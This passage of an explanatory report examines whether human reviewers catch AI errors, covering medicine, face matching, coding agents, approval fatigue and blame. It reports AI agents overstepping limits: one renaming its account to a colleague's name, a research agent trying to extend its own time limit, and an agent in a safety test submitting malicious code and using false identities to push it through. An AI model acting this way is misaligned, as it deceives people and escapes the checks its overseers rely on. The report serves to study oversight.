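A real failure would probably be slower and less complete than this one, which might make it harder to spot. But doctors would also have a patient to examine and other test results to compare, which might make it easier. Sánchez describes a real case, the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who independently checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases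 and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been seeing those alerts one patient at a time, which isn't enough to calculate a miss rate.

### Rare errors and fading skills

Experiments on automation bias usually make errors common, so that a few dozen doctors will see enough of them. Reviewers of a good product might go weeks without seeing one. Laboratory work on visual search suggests that rare errors are easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

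The participants in that experiment weren't supervising an AI system, so its percentages can't safely be applied to people who are. But the mechanism seems likely to apply, since a person who keeps finding nothing learns to stop looking early. Such a reviewer will also make few false overrides, because she rarely changes anything. In the formula, d and f both drift towards zero, and the error rate after review is close to the rate before it. This does little direct harm unless the organisation has relaxed its other precautions because it believes someone is checking.

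Reviewers may also lose the skill that qualified them to check. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI detection tool. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

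The study can't establish whether AI caused the fall of six percentage points in three months, because AI use was not randomly assigned and the patients in the later period may have differed in ways the analysis missed. It also did not measure whether the doctors would recover their skills with practice. If AI did cause the fall, one that large in so short a time would be alarming. The result suggests that when a policy relies on human review as a fallback, the fallback may weaken as people use the AI more.

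### Two heads, one answer

Reviewers can also fail by trusting a system too little. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people on Amazon's online job platform to predict how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date before trial. Those who saw a risk assessment program's score still predicted less accurately than the program alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the program's. Seeing the score also led them to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones. The participants were members of the public, and judges might do better. But the result raises doubts about *Loomis* and other policies that rely on human discretion to correct a score's faults.

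*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool will care about the first result. A regulator deciding whether an AI system needs a human reviewer should care more about how people with AI compare with the AI alone.

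That depends mostly on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with two tasks from a single study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
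|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks. Human judgment cut it to 10% for the birds and raised it to 31% for the hotel reviews. The researchers hypothesize that people who know birds can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are close to guessing about hotel reviews are also close to guessing about when to overrule the AI. This fits the formula well, since only d and f can differ between the two rows.

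The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and do the calculations. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself. The team checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the data may contain errors, though the agreement with the 2024 result is reassuring.

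Averages like these hide a lot of variation. They also cover only what the researchers chose to measure, usually accuracy, quality or speed. A reviewer who makes a system slightly less accurate overall but prevents its rare disasters would look like a failure in these studies.

### The argument in JAMA

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) go further than the meta-analysis in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August. They argue that for medicine's thinking tasks, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. They write that keeping a doctor in the loop to correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

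The argument rests on a 2024 finding that adding people to a better-performing AI lowers its performance, and on the premise that AI is overtaking doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) presents evidence for the second premise. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. In a trial with diabetes patients, a voice-based AI reached the best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days when doctors adjusted the dose.

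The essay argues that doctors would worsen such a system's performance because of loss of skill and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. A reviewer can both overrule the AI's correct answers because of algorithm aversion and accept its mistakes because of automation bias, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment may have done.

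A trial that Sánchez reviews supports the essay quite directly. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for their reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little or nothing from access to a model that did far better than they did. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors would have a wider gap to close with a stronger model.

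The second premise is the weaker one. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Some of the comparisons also put doctors at a disadvantage. In a Microsoft study, AI correctly diagnosed about four times as many difficult cases as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of Emanuel's three co-authors also have a financial stake in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to read the evidence closely, though it doesn't make the meta-analysis wrong.

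Doctors reacted fiercely. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Many people wouldn't, but his argument is about what patients want, while the essay's claim is about accuracy, and only in thinking tasks, not the many physical ones. The physician Vinay Prasad, however, was surprised that anyone would think the central claim impossible.

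Sumant Ranji makes a better objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Doctors have learned from decades of work on hospital quality that improving a measurable step in care often fails to improve patients' health, and most of the studies in the essay measure steps. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support led to better records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. Because the clinicians were working with the AI, the trial didn't test how AI would do alone, but it gives reason not to treat a higher diagnostic score as proof of better care.

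One can accept the average result but reject the policy the essay bases on it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person received the AI's opinion and then made the final decision. This way of using a reviewer apparently works poorly when the AI is better than the person. But we can learn little from it about a doctor who handles only the cases that are difficult for the AI, or who checks a random sample to see whether the system still works.

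### Where reviewers catch errors

Some reviewers do well. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. The test used pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial face recognition programs had wrongly matched, with the most similar pairs chosen at each of three security settings. Each volunteer judged nine of these pairs and three pairs that showed the same person.

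At the software's loosest setting, the volunteers rejected more than 90% of the false matches. At the strictest, they rejected about 80%, even though the software would confuse such pairs less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The decline fits the expectation that a better system leaves harder errors. But 80% is still high for people who had no training and mostly finished all twelve pairs within ten minutes. Trained examiners would probably do better. The volunteers also let through nearly twice as many false matches from some programs as from others, although the programs were about equally accurate.

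The study's volunteers accepted only 67% of the true matches, a false override rate of about 33%. Given that rate and the correction rate, review at the strictest setting would reduce the total number of errors only if at least 29% of the software's matches were false. The 33% surely overstates the rate in everyday use, because the researchers picked the true pairs that the software had found least alike, and showing people mostly mismatched pairs may have encouraged them to answer "different". Even so, it shows that the effect of review on total errors depends on the false override rate as well as the correction rate.

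Whether 29% is a high bar depends on how someone uses the software. At an airport gate that compares each traveller with one passport photograph, very few matches will be false, and a reviewer this suspicious would mostly delay honest people. But if a police officer compares one face with a million photographs, at a setting that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, the software will return about ten false matches and at most a few true ones. The case for review is strong here because most of the matches are wrong and because wrongly arresting someone is much worse than losing a lead.

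The volunteers also never saw the software's result, so automation bias couldn't affect them. An officer normally knows that the software has reported a match. In the Nottingham study, seeing the AI's output cut the readers' detection of missed cancers by nearly half. If a reported match had an equally strong effect, the 80% would fall below 45%. Nobody has shown that it does, but a police force shouldn't assume that it will get the higher figure.

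Evidence from real work is rarer and in some ways more encouraging. A technical fault in Allegheny County's child welfare software, whose risk scores Green had criticised, caused it to show some screeners wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the records and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

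Unlike the radiologists in the laboratory, the screeners were doing their own jobs, with real children at stake. They also had information that the score did not capture, such as what the caller had just told them, and this could be the most important difference. A reviewer with only the system's information has to interpret it better than the system does, whereas one with a separate source can catch errors without being more skilled. The study can't show that the screeners made the right decision about each child, since the researchers could tell only that a score was miscalculated. It also doesn't justify the county's reasoning, because Green objected to relying on such corrections in the first place.

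Another real-world trial looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's reports and found none. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist either directly or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot wrote a report for the specialist with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. If they were copying, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on patients who had not used the chatbot, but a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did no better than chance.

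This is good evidence that the chatbot didn't distort the specialists' notes as a whole, but weaker evidence that the specialists were checking its work. Its reports seem to have been mostly sound, and contradicted the specialists' notes in fewer than 6% of cases. A doctor who copied a sound report would write much the same thing as one who reached the same conclusion independently. Telling them apart would have required planting errors in the reports, which would have been unethical with real patients. So the trial does not contradict the experiments in which doctors followed bad advice.

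MASAI, the largest trial with encouraging results, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings did not increase, as they might have if the readers had been missing more. Any automation bias among the radiologists did not leave the women in the AI group worse off on these measures.

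The MASAI trial supports adding AI to human readers, but it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their images read by AI alone. Most of the favourable evidence in medicine has the same gap. One exception is a program for detecting diabetic eye disease, which met its targets in a trial of 900 people with no specialist checking its results. It found 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

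### Tests of remedies

The most obvious remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the system's. Google recommended this in 2019, and it is easy to arrange. Half the participants in the heart-sound trial worked this way, and it did not help. In the final block, when the AI was always wrong, they got 52% of the answers right, while those who saw the AI's advice first got 65%. Groups of 24 are too small to conclude that the method backfires, but participants who had written down a correct answer often gave it up after seeing the AI disagree.

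There may still be reasons to have reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the advice. Schlicker and her co-authors point out that it could keep doctors' skills in practice, which would matter if the Polish result on colonoscopy is real. It also leaves a record of reviewers' first judgements, which an organisation could use to measure d and f for its own staff.

Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and her co-authors compared experiments in 2024 and found that telling people why the AI had reached its answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference to the results. Dratsch had suggested both as safeguards for radiologists. In the 2026 analysis, people who got explanations gained more from the AI than people who did not, but only when measured against working alone. The explanations may simply have persuaded people to follow a good system more often.

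Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments were unfair to people. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants in a typical study did about 30 tasks in one sitting, without practice and without learning whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. When participants received both explanations and feedback, person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). When they received explanations without feedback, the pair did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31).

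This makes sense, since it's hard to learn when to distrust an adviser if nobody tells you when the adviser was wrong. But the comparison is between studies that also differed in other ways, and none of them varied feedback experimentally. Feedback is also hard to provide in some jobs. A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy that she missed something, but a welfare reviewer who wrongly confirms a refusal will hear about it only if the applicant appeals, and a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what that person would have done if released. For reviewers and judges like these, the experiments without feedback, which had more pessimistic results, may be more realistic.

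There is little good evidence on whether training helps. The 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had 20 hours of training and wrong advice still misled them, so training of that kind is not a complete solution. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse without the course. Still, the result casts doubt on the AI Act's reliance on awareness.

Warnings about specific cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians, all with AI training, worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable its advice was likely to be. They scored 7.6 percentage points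 higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light's colour came from the average rating of three other language models, so the most successful remedy here used AI to check the AI and show the human where to look. This makes sensible use of a doctor's limited attention, but it moves some of the burden back to software. If the three models share ChatGPT's weaknesses, the light may be green when it should be red, and a doctor who has learned to rely on it may be less likely to catch the error than one with no light.

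The remaining option is to divide the work between the person and the system. In their first meta-analysis, Vaccaro and her co-authors found only three experiments that had divided a task in advance, giving the AI the parts it did better. The results leaned positive but were too few to show much. By 2026 there was more evidence, and arrangements with some division of labour came closer to beating the better of person and AI, or beat it more often, than those without. This too is a comparison between studies, so researchers may have chosen to divide tasks that were well suited to it. MASAI divided work in this way on a large scale. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists would read a woman's images, so second readings went to the cases most likely to need them.

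## Supervising AI agents

A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan has one answer to compare with one image. Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a plan, dozens or hundreds of steps, and whatever those steps changed, and often sees all of this only after the agent has finished.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator access to the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to a different colleague and waited for an answer. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Anyone checking the result would see that there was no server, but the renamed account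 is much easier to miss because nobody had asked for it.

Data & Society uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can make mistakes at either step. In this run the goal was clear, but renaming the account was a bad plan, and writing to the wrong person was a mistake in execution. A user who gives an agent a task also lets it decide how to do the task, so she has to check both the agent's decisions and its work.

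Institute researchers Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh watched scientists deal with this gap in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents analyse fruit fly data. A supervisor can steer an agent before it starts, monitor it while it runs, or audit its work afterwards.

### Auditing afterwards

The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's results and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the range the laboratory had set as correct, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The lead researcher, who appears under the name Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists found the shortcut only because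 they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

An audit like this requires a usable record and time to read it. In another test that Data & Society cites, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking the agent to explain its actions is quicker, but the explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

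The record often contains what an auditor needs. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error behind the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the whole record might have done better, but only after the agents had built the rest of their work on the error. The researchers used an AI model, Claude, to read and label the runs, and it had high confidence in fewer than half of its records. The sample also includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

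### Monitoring during the work

Monitoring should catch an error before the agent builds on it, but the supervisor has to understand the work as fast as the agent does it. Ryo solved this by looking at very little. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo plotted the positions of two leg tips as lines. If the lines did not rise and fall in turn, something was already wrong with the data, and there was no point in going on to the labels.

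The check is quick because Ryo knows how flies walk and chose one signal that depends on it. But it can miss errors that leave the signal intact. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the lines in the plot still alternate and look fine. The laboratory also did not watch its agents continuously, so the example illustrates what a monitor should look for but does not show that people can keep monitoring for hours.

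Developers seem to do little monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, held in July and August 2025. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. Two said that correcting an agent midway was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This approach made sense for the small tasks they delegated, because a failed attempt wasted only a few minutes. It would work less well for a task that runs for hours. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, so habits elsewhere may differ.

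### Steering beforehand

A supervisor can also prevent mistakes by limiting what the agent can access and telling it how to do the task, if she can foresee what might go wrong. The fly researchers argued over how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the form of the answer. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Because the laboratory was testing the agents, its supervisor worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the question.

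An ordinary user has to choose how much of the method to write out for an agent. If she writes out all of it, she has done much of the work herself, but the agent will fill any gaps she leaves with its own assumptions. In one small laboratory trial, the agent did slightly worse with a minimal prompt and cost more to run with a maximal one.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into planning the agent's work. They listed files the agent must not delete, broke large tasks into small ones, and went back and forth with the agent over a plan before it wrote any code. One learned to do this after an agent left to itself produced "a hodgepodge of a project". A plan is much shorter than the code that follows from it, so it is a good place to focus limited attention. But the agent may not keep to the plan, and even a firm limit helps only if the agent cannot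 change it. When Sakana AI tested a research agent in 2024, some experiments ran over their time limit, and the agent tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### When the code looks fine

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers take after an agent finishes. Developers treat the agreed plan as an account of what the agent did, take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skim, and trust the agent when they don't know the subject. One developer who trusted the agent in this way released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier. The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, and reading every line would indeed use up much of the time the agent saves. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is still worrying, because it means that developers check least where they are least able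 to notice a mistake.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI agent's code passes its tests but is wrong. Each of 36 participants, all with at least basic Python, completed six short programming tasks with an agent whose first answers the researchers controlled. The agent's first code was correct in two tasks and had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

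The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had succeeded. The time they spent was a better indicator of success than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repairs themselves.

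In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory test, but often in the wrong way. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant ran no check aimed at the task's particular requirements. In five, they tested for a different problem. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, and in the last four they recognised it but failed to fix it.

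Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. This fits Berger and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers need feedback, although practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants who met a silent defect right after a visible failure resolved 12 of 24, while those who had a correct task in between resolved 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

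The 39% is not a general estimate of how well people supervise agents. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so different defects would have produced a different average. The participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more carefully if the task had been serious. But real projects have far more code to check.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and wait until a person agrees. This case-by-case review weakens in practice because the requests are frequent and mostly harmless, so users learn to click through them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

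Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they review permission requests less carefully than plans. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

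Anthropic also ran a direct test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results in August 2026 to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most individual and small-team customers, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and a developer whose own files were at risk would probably take more care. The announcement also doesn't give the automated check's false override rate, here the share of harmless commands it blocks.

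The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have interrupted the user every time. A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses, which the testers rarely did. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

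Some experienced users seem to monitor agents instead of approving every action. The news site The Decoder reports on another Anthropic study, in which experienced users let Claude Code work without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. The same study found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is the opposite of what is needed if harder tasks require closer supervision, but it is unsurprising if complex tasks involve more steps than anyone wants to approve.

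### How much one person can check

The limit is partly arithmetic. If an agent takes r actions an hour and a proper check takes t seconds, one person can examine this share of them:

Share examined = 3,600 / (r × t)

The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about 267 an hour. Suppose a supervisor needs a minute to understand an action and decide whether it was right. The table shows how much she could check with one such agent and with several at once, and how fast she would have to work to check everything.

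| Agents | Actions per hour | Share examined at 60 seconds each | Share examined at 15 seconds each | Time per action to examine all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 267 | 22% | 90% | 13.5 seconds |
| 5 | 1,336 | 4.5% | 18% | 2.7 seconds |
| 20 | 5,345 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 0.7 seconds |

A supervisor who picks actions at random can't expect to correct a larger share of the errors than the share of actions she examines, however good she is. With five agents and a minute per check, she would miss at least 95% of the errors on average.

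Most actions do not need a minute of review, though. The agent spent most of its run reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent: the new account name and the message to the wrong person. If the supervisor saw only actions of that kind, she would have about five to review an hour, with 11 minutes for each. The job would then be manageable, but, as with Google's reviewers, it would depend on whatever selects the cases she sees.

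### Wearing down the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", a deeper problem than too many requests. To notice an agent's mistake, a person needs to know the subject and understand the current state of the work, and people learn both by doing the work themselves. The more the agent does, the less practice its supervisor gets, so she is least prepared when it fails and she has to take over. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial systems as an irony of automation.

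They think current agents make the problem worse because designers start from what the agent can display, not what a person needs to notice, and so produce long logs and a stream of approval requests. They also fear a feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that describe their work that way, and the next version will be harder to check. This is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

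The argument combines a loss of attention with a loss of skill, and the evidence for the two differs. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test concerns attention during a single session, and a break might restore it. Losing skill takes longer, and most of the evidence for it comes from studies of other kinds of work, like the Polish colonoscopy study, or from people's own accounts. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty". But the participants in their experiment got better at catching defects over the session, once they had seen their results. People may therefore get worse at supervising agents mainly when nobody tells them what they missed. Passi co-wrote the Data & Society report and the interview study as well as this paper, so the three are not independent.

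One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow and authorise as they happen. This explains why adapting is harder, but not why it would be impossible, and the experienced users who switched from approving to interrupting may be an early sign of adaptation. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an interface can't make a tired person less tired or an unqualified person qualified. A third objection is that better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that such agents have not been demonstrated, and that training on the approval of worn-out users could make matters worse.

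The paper recommends that developers reserve approval requests for decisions that need human judgment and group related steps so that a person can review them together. It recommends that employers rotate reviewers, have them practise regularly without AI, and not assign reviews to anyone who gains from approving the work. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic did much the same with its dangerous commands, and an employer could use the method to measure its own staff's correction rate. The employer could also use the results to judge their performance, as the paper admits. The paper tests none of its proposed measures, and one of them, having reviewers record their own view first, did not help the doctors in the heart-sound trial.

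### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, human review stopped an AI agent from doing harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some safety filters switched off to measure their full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used false identities to press for its acceptance. The project's maintainer, who decides which contributions go in, refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

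A student in Texas named Demir had also noticed the code and posted a warning on the project's page, according to a Reuters account in Carrier Management (2026). Two other users replied with detailed arguments that the warning was wrong, but Demir did not back down. Demir had assumed that the opponent was a human hacker and learned otherwise only when AISI got in touch.

These two people were in a much better position than someone clicking through permission requests. They had a single contribution to judge, it had not yet taken effect, and the maintainer had the authority to reject it. Neither was using the agent or waiting for it to finish a task. These conditions meet most of the requirements for meaningful human oversight. But this is one case, and nobody knows how often a maintainer would accept such a contribution. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success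 was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

From 25 to 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened, so the people responsible for the agents noticed only later. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that general monitoring raised the alarm after picking up unusual network traffic. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. They could have done so at any time, but hadn't known they needed to. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and it will require a justification each time an evaluation gives agents internet access.

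## Who is blamed, and what could replace reliance on the reviewer

If the maintainer had accepted the agent's malicious code in July 2026, people would probably have asked why the maintainer hadn't checked it properly. The maintainer had not built the agent, turned off its safety filters or given it internet access, but was the last person in a position to stop it. Critics of human oversight think that blame often lands on someone in that position, and that this does further damage. Their argument has four steps:

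1. Reviewers cannot reliably catch a system's errors.
2. Their presence still persuades officials and the public to accept a risky system.
3. When the system does harm, the reviewers take the blame.
4. The companies that build such systems, and the organisations that buy them, therefore have less reason to fix them.

Green makes this argument about government software, and it is stronger than the claim that review is ineffective. If all four steps hold, adding a reviewer can leave people worse off, because without one the agency might have repaired the software or never bought it.

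Experiments mostly support the first step, though there are exceptions. For example, untrained volunteers rejected about 80% of the hardest false face matches. The other three steps concern how governments, companies and courts behave, so most of the evidence on them comes from cases.

### Why a reviewer is reassuring

In-Mind's psychology article *Human oversight of AI* reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human takes part, but only limited evidence that the human makes it safer. It gives the example of two hospitals that use the same AI tool to write treatment plans. One follows the plans automatically, and at the other a doctor reviews them first. People assume that the doctor could explain the plan, listen to objections and answer for the result. Even a token human role can make AI feel more familiar, just as a picture of a credit card on the screen makes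 paying by phone feel more familiar.

These studies measure how patients and the public feel, often about uses of AI they have only imagined. They don't show that a hospital or regulator would have rejected the tool if no doctor had been involved.

Arizona's rules for self-driving cars are more direct evidence, because they required less of companies that kept a person in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes them in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its account of the Uber crash in Tempe. From 1 March 2018, a company that tested cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that they met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that they could reach a reasonably safe state if the driving system failed. Uber kept a driver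 in its cars, so it did not have to declare anything, and it filed nothing. Seventeen days after the rule took effect, one of its cars killed a pedestrian. A declaration probably wouldn't have prevented the death, since the state had no process for checking what companies wrote.

An agency can also use reviewers to defend software that it has praised as better than people. Green's example is the Austrian employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review.

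Green adds that even perfect reviewers would do harm by lending legitimacy to software that nobody should use, because critics would find it harder to object once the errors were under control. This is an odd complaint about reviewers, because if they caught the errors, critics would have to justify their remaining objections to the software on other grounds, and could justify some of them. Green makes a stronger objection when he says that agencies rely on reviewers without finding out whether they catch any errors.

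### The driver in Tempe

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense.

Elish used the Tempe crash as an example before the official investigation had finished. The final findings make it a hard test of the idea, because the driver had done something plainly wrong. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to watch both the road and the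 driving system as the probable cause.

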